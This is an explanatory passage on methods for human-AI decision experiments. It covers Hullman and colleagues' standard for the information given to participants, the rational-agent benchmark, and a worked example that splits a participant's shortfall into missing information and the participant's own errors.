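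This sample includes two of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Bansal and colleagues' study met the standard for information but used a different payoff in the analysis. Lai and Tan's met it only in some conditions, presumably those that stated the AI's accuracy. Hullman and colleagues still see value in studies that fall short, because a randomised experiment can show that one display leads to better decisions than another even if it can't show that anyone decided badly.

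Hullman and colleagues argue that if researchers rely on participants' everyday knowledge to fill the gaps, the experiment also tests how well participants' guesses match the researcher's data. For example, someone who has never seen an AI's track record will still guess that high confidence means better advice. Participants may do badly only because their assumptions differ from the researcher's.

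The benchmark can still be useful even if participants had no way to reach it. R shows how much the signals could be worth to someone who understood them, which a designer wants to know before spending money on training or a new display. It also gives different conditions a common ceiling. Hullman and colleagues themselves defend the rational agent as a well-understood standard for interpreting behaviour.

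A second benchmark, which gives the rational agent only the information participants had, can show how much of the gap between R and B comes from participants' own mistakes. Suppose the experimenter told participants in the running example that the AI is right on 76 of 100 cases and people on 72, but didn't explain what the confidence reports mean. An agent with only this information would always follow the AI and score 76. Then 8 points of the person's 9.2-point shortfall from R would be due to the information the experimenter left out, and at most 1.2 to the person's own mistakes.
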